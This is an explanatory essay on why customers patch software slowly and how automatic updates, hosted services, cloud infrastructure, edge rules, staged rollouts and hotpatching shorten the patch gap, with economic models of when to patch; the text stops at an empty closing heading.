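# Automatic updates and cloud hosting as remedies for slow patching by customers

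## Slow patching and three ways to patch for the customer

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. In computer security, the flaw is one that an attacker could use to do things such as read private data or take over the machine. Most organisations run programs that somebody else wrote, so the vendor has to write and release a patch, and the customer has to install it before it protects them. Customers often take weeks to do this. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch, work out what it repairs, and look for machines that still lack it.

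Vendors and cloud providers can shorten the delay by patching software for the customer. Home users are used to this because their browsers update in the background and their webmail has nothing to install. Large organisations let vendors and cloud providers patch some of their software but control patching of the rest themselves.

### One flaw, from report to repair

React is a free library of code that many websites use to build their pages. According to the timeline from React (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it on 29 November 2025. Security staff at Meta confirmed the flaw the next day, a fix existed by 1 December, and the React team released the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It let a stranger with no password run code on a server running React by sending it a specially built web request.

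Those four days were the vendor's part. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team divides the life of a bug in much the same way. Somebody finds the bug, and the team triages it by checking that it is real, rating its severity and assigning it to someone. A developer fixes it, the company releases an update, and the update takes effect when the browser restarts, which is the only step that depends on the user.

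An organisation that runs its own servers has far more to do after the release. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, lists the usual steps. Staff decide how urgent the patch is, schedule it, download it, check that it is genuine and test it. Then they distribute and install it, restart or redeploy systems where needed, and deal with side effects. Afterwards they should confirm that the patch has taken effect, and keep checking that nobody has removed it or restored an old copy from a backup. The React patch was more complicated because many sites had React inside a larger framework, and the React team's notice gave a different install command for each release line of the most prominent one, Next.js. Some site owners were vulnerable even though they had never used the feature that contained the flaw.

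A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, so no customer can patch against it. An *n-day* is a flaw that attackers use after the fix is public, on machines that lack it. The React flaw became an n-day almost at once. Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for other people's websites, reports scanning and attempted break-ins within hours of the announcement in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the first real public exploit code to about 30 hours after the announcement.

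The *patch gap* is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when it takes effect on a given machine. The gap can begin before the official release. For example, Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix as soon as a developer adds it, and Google says a fix normally takes weeks to reach the version most people run. Google therefore copies security fixes straight into that version, depending on their severity.

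Customers who wait for news of a flaw before they update also take a risk, because the update sometimes comes out first. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, separate the date on which a vendor releases an update from the date on which the flaw appears in the public database. If the update comes first, they call an attack between the two dates preventable, because the fix was already out, but the attack will still hit a customer who was waiting for the database entry.

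### How long customers take

The most widely quoted figures come from Verizon, the US telecoms company, which publishes a yearly study of breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The study also looked at flaws on the list of "known exploited" vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence. Organisations should patch these first, because attackers are known to be using them. Across 13,000 organisations, only 26% of these flaws had been fully patched, down from 38%.

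The median of 43 days looks far too slow against the hours that attackers needed for React. The comparison is a little unfair, since site owners presumably hurried more than usual for a flaw with the maximum score. But they would have had to patch more than thirty times as fast as the median to finish before exploit code was circulating in public.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion records of individual repairs that Qualys, the security company Abbasi writes for, supplied to Verizon. In 2025, 35% of the instances of known-exploited flaws in that data were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaws, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or some 47 million instances, had no repair in prospect.

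Abbasi also reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, far shorter than Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. A company with a thousand vulnerable machines may fix most of them in a week and the last one two months later, so the median time per machine would be much shorter than the median time to finish the whole job. The longer figure matters more for an attacker who needs only one way in.

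The 9-day median did not change from the year before, but the patching load grew from 68.7 million instances of listed flaws to 527.3 million in four years. AI tools for finding flaws are likely to increase it further. Abbasi concludes that no extra spending on staff, tools or process will close the gap under the present way of working. Qualys sells the automated alternative, so this conclusion deserves more suspicion than the counts do.

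The harm from slow patching is harder to measure. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. The share was 20% the year before, CyberScoop reported. But the 31% includes zero-days as well as n-days, so the share that faster patching could have prevented must be lower.

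Governments have responded with deadlines. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank flaws by risk and fix the worst ones quickly. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if it is on a machine exposed to the internet, attackers are already using it, they can automate the attack, and a successful attack would give them control of the system. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a CISA official who said that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell under the three-day rule, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Even three days is longer than the 30 hours React exploit code took to spread.

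### Three routes around the customer

Suppliers can reduce what customers have to do instead of pressing them to patch faster. They do this by pushing updates to customers' machines, running the software on their own servers, or maintaining the infrastructure that customers' software runs on or behind.

A *pushed update* is one that the vendor delivers and installs by default, without the customer having to decide each time. It suits *on-premises* software, which runs on machines that the customer manages. Chrome has worked this way since 2008. The browser downloads the new version quietly and switches to it at the next restart. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release together take one to two days. The restart is left to the user, and waiting for it can add significantly to the risk, according to Google.

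The vendor decides when to release an update, but the customer can refuse or delay it. A company's administrators can turn automatic updates off. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises against this, but it is not uncommon on company networks, according to Di Tizio and colleagues. Administrators can also choose a slower channel. Windows Report's *Google Chrome Doubles Its Release Pace With a Two-Week Cycle* explains that Chrome moved to a new major version every two weeks in September 2026, but companies that want fewer changes can stay on an eight-week cycle. Google recommends the slower channel for highly sensitive settings where someone must vet each change. Administrators who want updates applied faster can set a policy that ends in a forced restart.

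A faulty pushed update damages the customer's machines. The vendor can withdraw the update or send a correction, but a computer that will not start cannot receive the correction, so the customer's staff have to repair it by hand. The customer also remains responsible for everything the updater does not touch, including settings, passwords and programs from other vendors.

*Hosted software*, also called software as a service (SaaS), removes the installation step. The vendor runs the program on its own servers, and all customers use the version the vendor chooses. Souppaya and Scarfone class it as a way of transferring risk, like buying insurance. Customers can seldom refuse an update without leaving the service. When an update goes wrong, the vendor has to repair it, which spares customers the work but leaves them little to do except wait.

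The vendor's own patching can be slow too. A hosted service contains other people's code, such as React, which the vendor has to patch like any other customer. Its clients normally cannot look inside to see whether it has done so. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal use, said that monthly scanning, which most of its older certified services rely on, is insufficient. It made new rules in line with CISA's deadlines mandatory from 7 December 2026, and will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them after 7 March 2027. The rules still allow providers to block the route to a flaw and leave the full repair for later.

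Customers remain responsible for accounts and permissions under any hosting arrangement, and they often fix problems with these slowly or incompletely. A vendor's patch would not have helped with any of the problems described here. Help Net Security's summary of the Verizon data includes the cloud accounts of third parties, the outside companies that other organisations depend on. Only 23% of these companies had completely fixed gaps in multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, half of the findings took close to eight months to fix.

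The third route is *infrastructure that the provider maintains*. Here the customer writes or chooses its own software, and a cloud provider looks after the layers underneath. How many layers depends on the service. With a rented virtual machine, the customer patches the operating system and everything above it. With a managed service, the provider patches those layers as well, and the customer answers for its own code, its configuration and its accounts. The industry calls this division *shared responsibility*. Amazon's notice about the React flaw, which appears in Rankiteo's *Amazon* (2025), is a clear example: customers of its managed services had nothing to do, and customers who ran React in their own environments, on rented machines for example, had to patch immediately. (Amazon's services did not have the flaw in the first place, so the case illustrates who is responsible for what, and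 tells us nothing about how fast Amazon patches.)

Customers generally accept the provider's maintenance as a condition of the service. If the provider makes a bad change to a shared layer, every customer on that layer may lose service, even those whose own software was working properly.

Providers can also protect software they do not maintain. An *edge rule* is a filter that a network provider applies in front of a customer's server to block attacks on a flaw not yet fixed there. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company had a rule against the React attack running on 2 December, the day before the flaw became public. Cloudflare switched the rule on for all customers, paying or not, whose React traffic passed through its firewall (Cloudflare, 2025). These customers did not have to do anything, or even know that their software used React.

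That head start depended on secrecy. The React team, which began working with hosting providers on 1 December, could warn a handful of companies in confidence, but it could not have warned every site owner without alerting the attackers too. This advantage of central defence does not depend on diligence, since even a perfectly run IT department would have started a day later than the providers.

An edge rule does not fix the flaw itself, however. A filter works by recognising attacks, so it may miss an attack in an unfamiliar form, and an attack may also reach the server by a path outside the filter. React and Cloudflare both told site owners to update anyway. A filter that sits in front of many websites can also take them all down. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) links an outage that December to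 Cloudflare's work against the React flaw.

An outage of this sort is a *shared failure*, in which one fault or breach harms many customers at once because they depend on the same supplier. Customers who patch slowly on their own schedules are open to n-day attacks for weeks, but their systems seldom all fail at the same time. The case for central patching therefore depends on how much exposure it removes on the layers the supplier controls and how much risk of shared failure it adds, and neither is easy to measure.

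## How a vendor or cloud provider delivers a fix

A pushed update depends on an *update client*, a small program on the customer's machine that does what an administrator would otherwise do by hand. For example, Chrome's client runs background tasks every hour, according to the specification published by Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. The client checks for new versions if at least five hours have passed since its last check, so a computer that stays on should detect a release within about six hours. Clients randomly stagger their checks because millions of simultaneous requests would overload the servers.

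A full update session has three phases under the draft protocol that Chromium has published:

1. The client sends the server a list of the programs it looks after and their versions. The server replies with any newer version and the addresses to download it from.
2. The client downloads the update and runs the installer. To save time it may fetch only the differences from the old version, and fall back on the complete file if that fails.
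3. The client reports back whether the installation succeeded, with an error code if it did not.

An attacker who controls the network, in a café for example, might try to send the client a false update. Digital signatures let the client detect and reject it. The vendor signs each file with a private key, and nobody without that key can forge the signature. The client has the matching public key built in and rejects any file whose signature is not valid.

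The server signs its replies as well. If only the files were signed, an attacker could record a genuine "no update available" reply and replay it for months, keeping the machine on a version with a known flaw. Chromium's *Client Update Protocol (CUP)* prevents this by having the client put a large random number in each request. The server's signature covers both its reply and a fingerprint of the request, including that number. A recorded reply has the fingerprint of an older request, so the client rejects it. An attacker can still keep the machine unpatched by blocking the traffic altogether. Signatures also don't help if someone steals the vendor's private key, since the client will accept anything signed with it.

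The client puts the new files on the disk but leaves the old code running in memory, so Chrome still needs a restart. Windows has the same problem on a larger scale. Iyigun (2021), in *Hotpatching on Windows*, explains that some core files are in use whenever the computer is on, and Windows cannot unload them while their code is running. If a monthly update includes even one such file, the whole update needs a restart. Companies typically allow three to five days after installation before forcing a restart, according to Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*. During those days, a report of successful installation shows only that the new files are in place, and the vendor does not yet know whether they work.

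### Staged rollout and its arithmetic

In a *staged rollout*, the vendor releases an update to successively larger groups of machines and stops if the early groups show faults. An update server can do this by offering the new version to some clients and reporting no update to the rest. Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, in a version from the browser's old six-week cycle, gives the stages for Windows and Mac as 5%, 15%, 50% and 100% of users. Android started at 1%, and Linux users all got the release at once. The current percentages may differ. With Chrome 110 in early 2023, Google also began releasing each major version to a small share of users a week early (*Change in release schedule from Chrome 110*).

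The first group should be large enough that a defect is likely to crash at least one machine in it. Suppose a defect crashes a share *p* of machines, and the vendor updates *n* machines chosen at random. The chance that a given machine does not crash is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one crashes is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of machines the defect crashes | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 5,000 machines | 500,000 machines |
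|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 99% |

If a defect affects a fraction *p* of machines, a group of about 3/*p* machines gives a 95% chance of seeing it. A defect that crashes every machine shows up on the first few, so updating more than a handful does unnecessary damage. A defect that affects one machine in 100,000 needs a group of about 300,000. No single group size suits both, which is a good reason to start with a very small group and expand it.

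The formula is too optimistic, though, because it assumes that one crash is enough to raise the alarm, and computers crash for many reasons. Suppose 1% of machines crash on an ordinary day, and the update adds one crash per thousand machines. Among 5,000 machines, the vendor would expect 50 ordinary crashes, give or take about 7, so it couldn't distinguish 5 extra ones from normal variation. The vendor would need roughly 90,000 machines for the extra crashes to stand out clearly (90 of them, against normal variation of about 30). Good crash reports greatly reduce this number, since many identical crashes in newly changed code are suspicious even when the total looks normal.

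The early group also has to resemble the rest. If a defect affects only one model of laptop and the group contains none, adding more machines of other kinds will not reveal it. Amazon's cloud business chooses its groups with this problem in mind. In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) reprinted an account by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, of how a typical team there releases changes. The first wave goes to a region with little traffic, to limit the damage. The second goes to a busy region, where customers will probably use every part of the new code. Later waves cover several regions at once. Within each wave, the new code starts on a single server or a similarly small unit, which usually handles at most 10% of the requests.

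Every stage leaves the machines further back in the queue exposed for longer. If Chrome's four desktop stages are equally spaced, the first 5% of machines do not wait, the next 10% wait one interval, the next 35% wait two, and the last half wait three, for an average of 2.3 intervals. With a day between stages, the average wait is 55 hours, while exploit code for the React flaw was public after about 30 hours. With six hours between stages, the average wait falls to 14 hours, but six hours is hardly enough time to learn anything from home computers that check for updates every five hours and may not restart for days.

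Meanwhile, the patch gap is open for everybody still waiting, because an attacker's machine may be in the first group.

A provider can tell sooner whether a change works on servers, because they handle requests all the time and the provider restarts them itself. Even so, the typical pipeline AWS describes waits at least an hour after each single-server stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later wave. It also avoids starting releases at night and at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond. A change reaches all regions in four or five business days.

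That is too slow for a flaw like React's, and the company has a faster path for urgent security fixes, with the same stages but shorter waits. Very senior engineers review the change, the team watches the release in person, and other changes stay out of the pipeline in the meantime. This compromise seems the right benchmark for others, since even a few minutes on one server will expose a defect that crashes everything.

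*Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) notes that Chrome's two-week release cycle puts fewer changes in each update, which makes it quicker to find the one that caused a fault.

### Halting and rolling back

A vendor can easily halt a rollout by having its server stop offering the update, but this does nothing for machines that already have the update. Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* states this limit for the pause button that Microsoft gives administrators. If a new version of Windows causes trouble on a certain kind of machine, Microsoft can also use a *safeguard hold* to keep the version from those machines until it has verified a fix, while other machines continue to receive it.

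A rollback restores the old code. Chrome's update protocol has a setting that allows a return to an older version. Windows has Known Issue Rollback, which Vernon (2021) introduced as a quick way to get an affected computer working again. It undoes only the faulty part of an update. Home computers receive the rollback automatically, but an administrator has to configure it on company-managed machines. Known Issue Rollback covers only non-security changes, according to Microsoft's *New resource on Known Issue Rollback (KIR) for Windows update management* (2025). Undoing a security fix would reopen a flaw that attackers can by then read about, so the vendor usually has to produce a corrected fix quickly.

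All these remedies need a working update client, which runs only after the operating system has started. If a defect crashes the operating system during startup, the machine cannot contact the server, so somebody has to start it in a recovery mode and remove the faulty file, often in person. The machine also cannot report the failure, and the vendor cannot tell from a missing report whether the computer has crashed or is just switched off.

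With Microsoft's *quick machine recovery*, a computer that repeatedly fails to start loads a small, separate recovery system, which connects to the network and looks for a repair. This works only if the recovery system is intact and can get online.

Cloud providers can recover from a faulty release more easily because they control the machine from outside. In the pipeline that AWS describes, a system monitors error rates, response times and processor load. If an alarm goes off during a release, the system restores the previous package, often before the engineer on call has started to investigate. If a server will not start, the provider can discard it and start another from the old package.

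Rollback can fail here too, for instance if the new code has already saved data in a format the old code cannot read. Amazon's teams therefore run old and new versions side by side in a test environment before release.

### Patching without a restart

A *hotpatch* takes effect in running software without a restart. Windows does this one function at a time, a function being a block of code that other parts of a program call to do a particular job. Iyigun describes the steps, which go roughly as follows:

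1. Windows loads a file with the corrected functions into memory beside the running program, after checking that the file was made for exactly that version.
2. It connects the corrected functions to the program's existing data, and to the existing functions that have not changed.
3. It overwrites one instruction at the start of each faulty function with a jump. The jump leads, through a short piece of connecting code, to the corrected function.
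4. It saves the overwritten instruction so that it can undo the change.

Every new call to the faulty function now runs the corrected one, which returns its result to the caller as usual. When Windows changes the instructions, it has to make sure that no processor is executing them.

The method does not suit every fix. A corrected function must take the same inputs and return the same kind of result as the original, because the code that calls it has not changed. According to Microsoft (2022), fixes that alter data structures or the communication between processes are also unsuitable. When a data structure changes, memory still holds data in the old layout, and a function that expects the new layout would misread it.

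Microsoft uses a similar technique on the database engine of its hosted service. A Microsoft engineer, in a reply the company published, calls the overwriting fairly simple. The hardest part is proving that the redirected function will do the right thing. For example, to make a program faster, a compiler may have copied a function's code into the places that use it, leaving no call to redirect.

Hotpatches also do not replace the old files on the disk. If the computer restarts for another reason, Windows loads the old files and applies the latest hotpatch again. Each hotpatch includes the earlier ones and fits a single *baseline*, the last full version that the machine installed with a restart. This limits the number of combinations Microsoft has to test. Eventually, a new baseline has to replace the files themselves. Microsoft's *Hotpatch updates* lists baselines for January, April, July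 and October, with hotpatches in the other eight months.

Microsoft departed from this schedule twice in 2026. June should have been a hotpatch month, but Microsoft announced an extra baseline in *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) to maintain the foundation for later hotpatches. September's update also required a restart because it changed components that Windows cannot update without one, according to Microsoft's *September 2026 Windows security update requires a restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026). With the regular baselines, that makes six months with a restart instead of the planned four. An ordinary Windows machine needs twice as many, but customers still cannot count on avoiding a restart in any particular month.

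Since May 2026, Microsoft has enabled hotpatching by default on eligible company machines, after four large customers reported reaching 90% coverage in half the time. Home computers do not qualify. Companies need certain licences, a recent version of Windows, Microsoft's management service and a particular security feature switched on, and machines without these get the ordinary monthly update. Administrators can still postpone a hotpatch, so hotpatching removes the wait for a restart but not delays the company chooses. Microsoft offers no automatic rollback if a hotpatch causes trouble, so someone has to uninstall it, which requires a restart.

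Google is working on another method for Chrome, which it calls *dynamic patching*. Chrome runs as several programs, or processes. A main process draws the window and manages the others, while child processes display web pages, handle graphics and so on. Google plans to replace the child processes one by one with new versions while the browser stays open. *Dynamic Binary Patching of Sub-Processes in a Multi-Process Browser Architecture* (Hara, 2026) describes how this could work. When the user goes to a new page, the browser would start the process for that page from the new version. It would restart the graphics and network processes when nothing is using them. The main process would stay on the old version throughout.

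Unlike a Windows hotpatch, this method never alters code in a running process, so it avoids the delicate step of inserting jumps to new code. But old and new processes have to work together, so an update cannot change the messages they exchange or the layout of the memory they share. Fixing a flaw in the main process would still require a full restart.

Google already has a simpler way to handle some of those restarts. On a Mac, Chrome often keeps running after the user has closed every window, and since version 150 it restarts itself at that point if an update is waiting. Such measures will matter more as releases speed up. Google is piloting two security releases a week, and a user who restarts the browser only every two weeks gets little benefit from the second one.

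### Patching the cloud

A cloud provider rents out *virtual machines*, which are complete computers simulated in software. Many share one physical machine, the *host*. The provider has to patch the host's own software, and restarting the host would normally interrupt every customer on it.

The provider can move running virtual machines to a host that already has the patch, a process called *live migration*. It copies a virtual machine's memory to the new host while the machine keeps running. The machine changes some of its memory during the copying, so the provider copies the changed parts again, and repeats this until little is left. It then pauses the machine for an instant, copies the remainder and resumes the machine on the new host.

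Suppose the machine has 64 gigabytes of memory, the network carries 5 gigabytes a second, and the machine changes half a gigabyte of its memory a second. The first pass takes about 13 seconds and leaves 6.4 gigabytes to copy again. Each later pass leaves a tenth as much as the one before, so after three passes the final pause lasts about 13 milliseconds. If the machine changes its memory faster than the network can copy it, the amount left to copy doesn't shrink, and the provider has to slow the machine down or accept a longer pause.

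The provider can also keep the virtual machines in memory while it updates the host beneath them, which interrupts them only briefly. Microsoft has such a method for its cloud, Azure, but according to Iyigun, security patches come so often that even short interruptions add up. Microsoft therefore hotpatched its Azure hosts, and did so for some time before it offered hotpatching to customers. In all these cases, the customer is still responsible for updating the operating system inside the virtual machine.

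A provider can patch the services it runs itself by replacing servers rather than repairing them in place. It can build a new package that includes the patch, start new servers from it and retire the old ones. As AWS describes its process, a team typically replaces at most a third of its servers in a region at a time, while the rest handle the traffic. A new server must pass health checks before the team retires the next old one. Operating-system patches go through a separate pipeline, so a failed test in the team's application code does not delay them. Teams also update third-party code to the latest versions automatically at least once a week. A hosted service that did this would pick up a patch like React's within days, even if nobody there had heard about it.

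Some operators build a complete second copy of the service with the fix, test it and then switch all the traffic over. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* includes this approach among its recommendations. Operators can switch back quickly as long as the old copy is still running, but they have to pay for two sets of servers in the meantime.

Edge rules, like the one Cloudflare wrote for the React flaw, filter out attacks without changing the vulnerable server. The provider decrypts each request on its own network, compares it with a list of patterns and drops those that match. Since a rule is a short piece of data, the provider can send it to its whole network very quickly. It is hard to write a pattern broad enough to catch reworded attacks but not so broad that it blocks legitimate customers. A provider can first run a new rule in a mode that only counts matches, but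 this leaves servers unprotected for some hours.

Before a patch exists, the main alternative is to turn off the vulnerable feature in the program's settings, but most flaws have no suitable setting. In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) looked for such workarounds, not counting firewall rules, for a sample of flaws in six widely used programs and found them for only 25.2%. The workarounds also tended to disable too much. For example, a flaw in the lighttpd web server affected only one login method, but the only available setting turned off all login methods.

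Huang and colleagues also found that patches for five open-source programs came out an average of 52 days after disclosure, and a third took more than 30 days. Their data are over ten years old, and vendors may well be faster now. Still, an edge rule is valuable during a wait that long.

### Program updates and content updates

An edge rule gives the filtering program new data without changing its code. Security software on customers' machines also separates code from data. A *program update* installs a new version of the code, while a *content update* delivers new data or detection rules for the existing code to read, such as a description of a new virus. Content updates need no restart, and vendors may send out several a day. They often go to all customers at once, with fewer checks than program updates. If customers choose to stay one version behind for safety, that choice may apply only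 to program updates.

Vendors send out detection rules quickly because the rules are needed against attacks already under way. But a data file that the program cannot handle may crash it, and if the program runs deep inside the operating system, as much security software does, the whole computer crashes too. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it did not do this with the content file that crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024.

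According to AWS, Amazon puts changes to settings through the same pipeline stages as changes to code, with the same automatic rollback, because a bad setting can do just as much damage.

Faster delivery makes it riskier to skip a staged rollout. If ten million machines each check for new content every ten minutes and the vendor publishes a faulty file to all of them at once, about a million pick it up every minute. If the vendor takes five minutes to notice the problem, the fault will have reached five million machines. Sending the file to 1,000 machines first and waiting ten minutes for them all to check would catch any fault that crashes every machine. It would catch a fault that crashes one machine in a thousand only 63% of the time, and only if the vendor realised that the file had caused the crash.

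## Models of patch timing and shared failure

Vendors first release an update to a minority of machines to find out whether it is faulty. Customers who postpone a patch often do the same thing informally by letting others try it first. Waiting lowers the risk of installing a bad patch but raises the risk of an attack. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) expressed this trade-off as a formula in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* and looked for data to use in it.

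### One customer's choice

Beattie and colleagues compare two expected costs on each day *t* after a patch comes out:

- Patching costs *F*(*t*) × *R* + *I*. *F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has reported yet, *R* is the cost of recovering from a bad patch, and *I* is the cost of installing it.
- Not patching costs *A*(*t*) × *B*. *A*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw, and *B* is the cost of recovering from it.

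*F* falls as other people try the patch, and *A* rises as attack tools spread. The rule is to patch on the first day when patching costs no more than not patching.

Beattie and colleagues estimated *F* from 136 entries, dated 1999 to 2001, in the public database of flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the faults in these patches came to light within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500. The rate of discovery seemed to drop after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

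Twenty faulty patches are weak evidence for such exact advice, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that the drops might be due to chance in a small sample. They also counted every revised patch as faulty, and Shostack, a co-author, later pointed out on a mailing list that they had not examined how severe the faults were. The share of patches that would stop a computer from working must have been smaller than 18%, perhaps much smaller.

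The rule itself also needs a correction. If *A*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in by day *t*, then a customer who patches on that day has already run that risk, and now takes on what remains of the risk of a bad patch. The expected loss is the sum of the two, plus the cost of installation:

*L*(*t*) = *I* + *F*(*t*) × *R* + *A*(*t*) × *B*

Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it lowers the second term by more than it raises the third. The best day to patch is when the decrease equals the increase, which is generally not the day when the two costs are equal.

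Suppose a bad patch costs $10,000 to recover from and a break-in costs $100,000. Suppose also that 18% of patches are bad, as in the data, and that half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days. Waiting for the first day then saves about $70 in expected damage from a bad patch. If the chance of a break-in is 0.02% a day, each day of waiting adds $20 in expected damage. The daily saving falls to $20 after 32 days, so that is the best time to patch. The table repeats the calculation for other attack rates and compares the results with 43 days, the median time Verizon reported for fully patching a flaw. It leaves out the cost of installation, which is the same on any day.

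| Chance of a break-in per day | Best day to patch | Expected loss on that day | Expected loss at 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49 | $750 | $760 |
| 0.02% | 32 | $1,140 | $1,190 |
| 0.05% | 9 | $1,700 | $2,480 |
| 0.2% | 0 | $1,790 | $8,930 |

On these numbers, taking 43 days to patch is close to ideal for a flaw that interests few attackers, but costs five times as much as it should for one that many are using. Under the original rule, the customer would wait about a week to patch the flaw in the last row, at an expected loss of $2,750. Slow patching can therefore be sensible for most flaws and still be very costly for a few. CISA ranks flaws by risk for roughly this reason.

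The weak point of Beattie and colleagues' model is the attack rate. They could not find a general figure, because many victims never report a break-in and the risk depends heavily on the site. They left each administrator to measure the rate locally, which I suspect very few could do. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled the same trade-off for large organisations, and they too say that practical use would need more detail, such as how much the business depends on each system. Di Tizio and colleagues instead replayed different update policies against a record of real attacks.

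Beattie and colleagues mention only in a footnote that if everyone followed their advice to wait, waiting would work much less well, because nobody would be trying the patches. A staged rollout addresses this by having the vendor choose which customers install a patch first. It can also speed up the discovery of faults, since the vendor gets crash reports automatically. If half of the remaining faults were found every day, instead of every 17.5 days, the best wait in the 0.02% row would drop from 32 days to 6, and the expected loss from $1,140 to about $150.

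### What delay costs everyone else

The formula covers only the customer's own losses. Some attack programs, called *worms*, copy themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next, so each unpatched machine endangers the others. Code Red, for example, was spreading through homes and companies less than a month after the patch came out, according to Government Technology.

*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models the risk that unpatched customers create for each other, which economists call an *externality*. In the model, customers value a program differently, but patching costs them all the same. The chance that an attack hits an unpatched customer is proportional to the share of customers who are unpatched, and the damage is proportional to the value that the customer gets from the program. Customers with a lot to lose therefore patch, while the others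 accept the risk to themselves and ignore the risk they create for each other.

In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, a free program is worth between $0 and $100,000 a year to its users, spread evenly, and patching costs $5,000 a year. An attack wipes out the year's value, and an unpatched user's chance of being hit is 80% of the share of users who have not patched. Users who get less than $25,000 a year from the program will not patch. They make up a quarter of all users, so each has a 20% chance of being hit. At a value of $25,000, the expected loss is $5,000, which equals the cost of patching.

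Patching and attacks together then cost an average of $4,375 per user. The lowest possible average is about $4,320, with 20% of users unpatched, so private choices leave slightly too many machines unpatched. A rebate of about $1,670 for each user who patches would close the difference. Forcing everyone to patch would raise the average to $5,000, because users with little at stake would pay more for patching than it saves. In this example, reducing the cost of patching to $1,000 would help far more than changing who decides, lowering the average to about $940 without compulsion.

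The full model includes prices and a profit-seeking vendor, and its results support the same conclusion. August and Tunca find that a rebate works best for commercial software when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, and that leaving customers alone is best when either is low. For free software, a tax on usage usually works better, presumably because it deters people who would use the program without patching it. Tunca (2004), presenting an early version of the work, said that mandatory patching did not help and generally reduced vendors' profits.

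This argument against compulsion is weaker than it looks, because the model leaves out people who never used the program. Attackers can use hijacked machines to send them spam or flood their websites with traffic. On the other hand, many attackers pick their targets one by one, and in those cases a neighbour's unpatched machine makes little difference.

August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, include both kinds of risk and add automatic updates as an option. They propose that vendors charge extra for the right to refuse updates and patch all other customers' machines automatically. A firm that wants to test every patch could still pay for that right, but a firm that never gets round to patching would have to pay for it too. In the model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched machines and raises the vendor's profit.

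Society can still end up worse off, particularly when automatic patching costs customers little. The vendor may raise prices enough to drive some customers away, or push others into choices that increase total losses. The model also treats the trouble an automatic update may cause as an expected cost to each customer, so it does not distinguish between crashes that happen one at a time and crashes that happen all at once.

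### Hosted software in the models

Hosting frees customers from having to decide when to patch, but it also makes them all depend on the same service. August, Niculescu and Shin (2014), in *Cloud Implications on Software Network Structure and Security Risks*, model a vendor that can sell the same program as a hosted service or as software that customers run themselves. In the model, the chance of an attack on the hosted service is proportional to its number of customers, since a bigger target attracts more attackers, and a successful attack harms all of them. Doubling the number of customers therefore doubles both the chance of an attack and the number of people harmed if it succeeds, so the expected number of victims quadruples.

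The same arithmetic applies to unpatched on-premises copies. If half of the vulnerable customers move to a hosted version that the same attack cannot reach, and the two versions are equally risky, the expected number of victims falls by half. The benefit comes from splitting customers between the two versions, so it would disappear if everyone moved to the hosted one.

Adding a hosted version lowers the average security loss when patching is expensive, because it attracts people who would otherwise have run unpatched copies. Security losses also always fall where attacks do little damage. When patching is cheap and attacks are very damaging, the average loss can go up, because the vendor sets prices to maximise profit and those prices can lead customers into riskier choices. As such a market becomes more dangerous, the vendor also tends to spend more on securing the on-premises version and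 less on securing the hosted one.

These results rest on some debatable assumptions. Customers in the model always get less value from the hosted version, so those with the most to lose stay on-premises and patch. The first assumption was more plausible in 2014, when hosted versions often had fewer features. The link between a service's size and its chance of being a target is also assumed, though reasonably. Attacks are the only risk on the hosted side, so the model doesn't cover outages or faulty updates.

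### The case against uniformity

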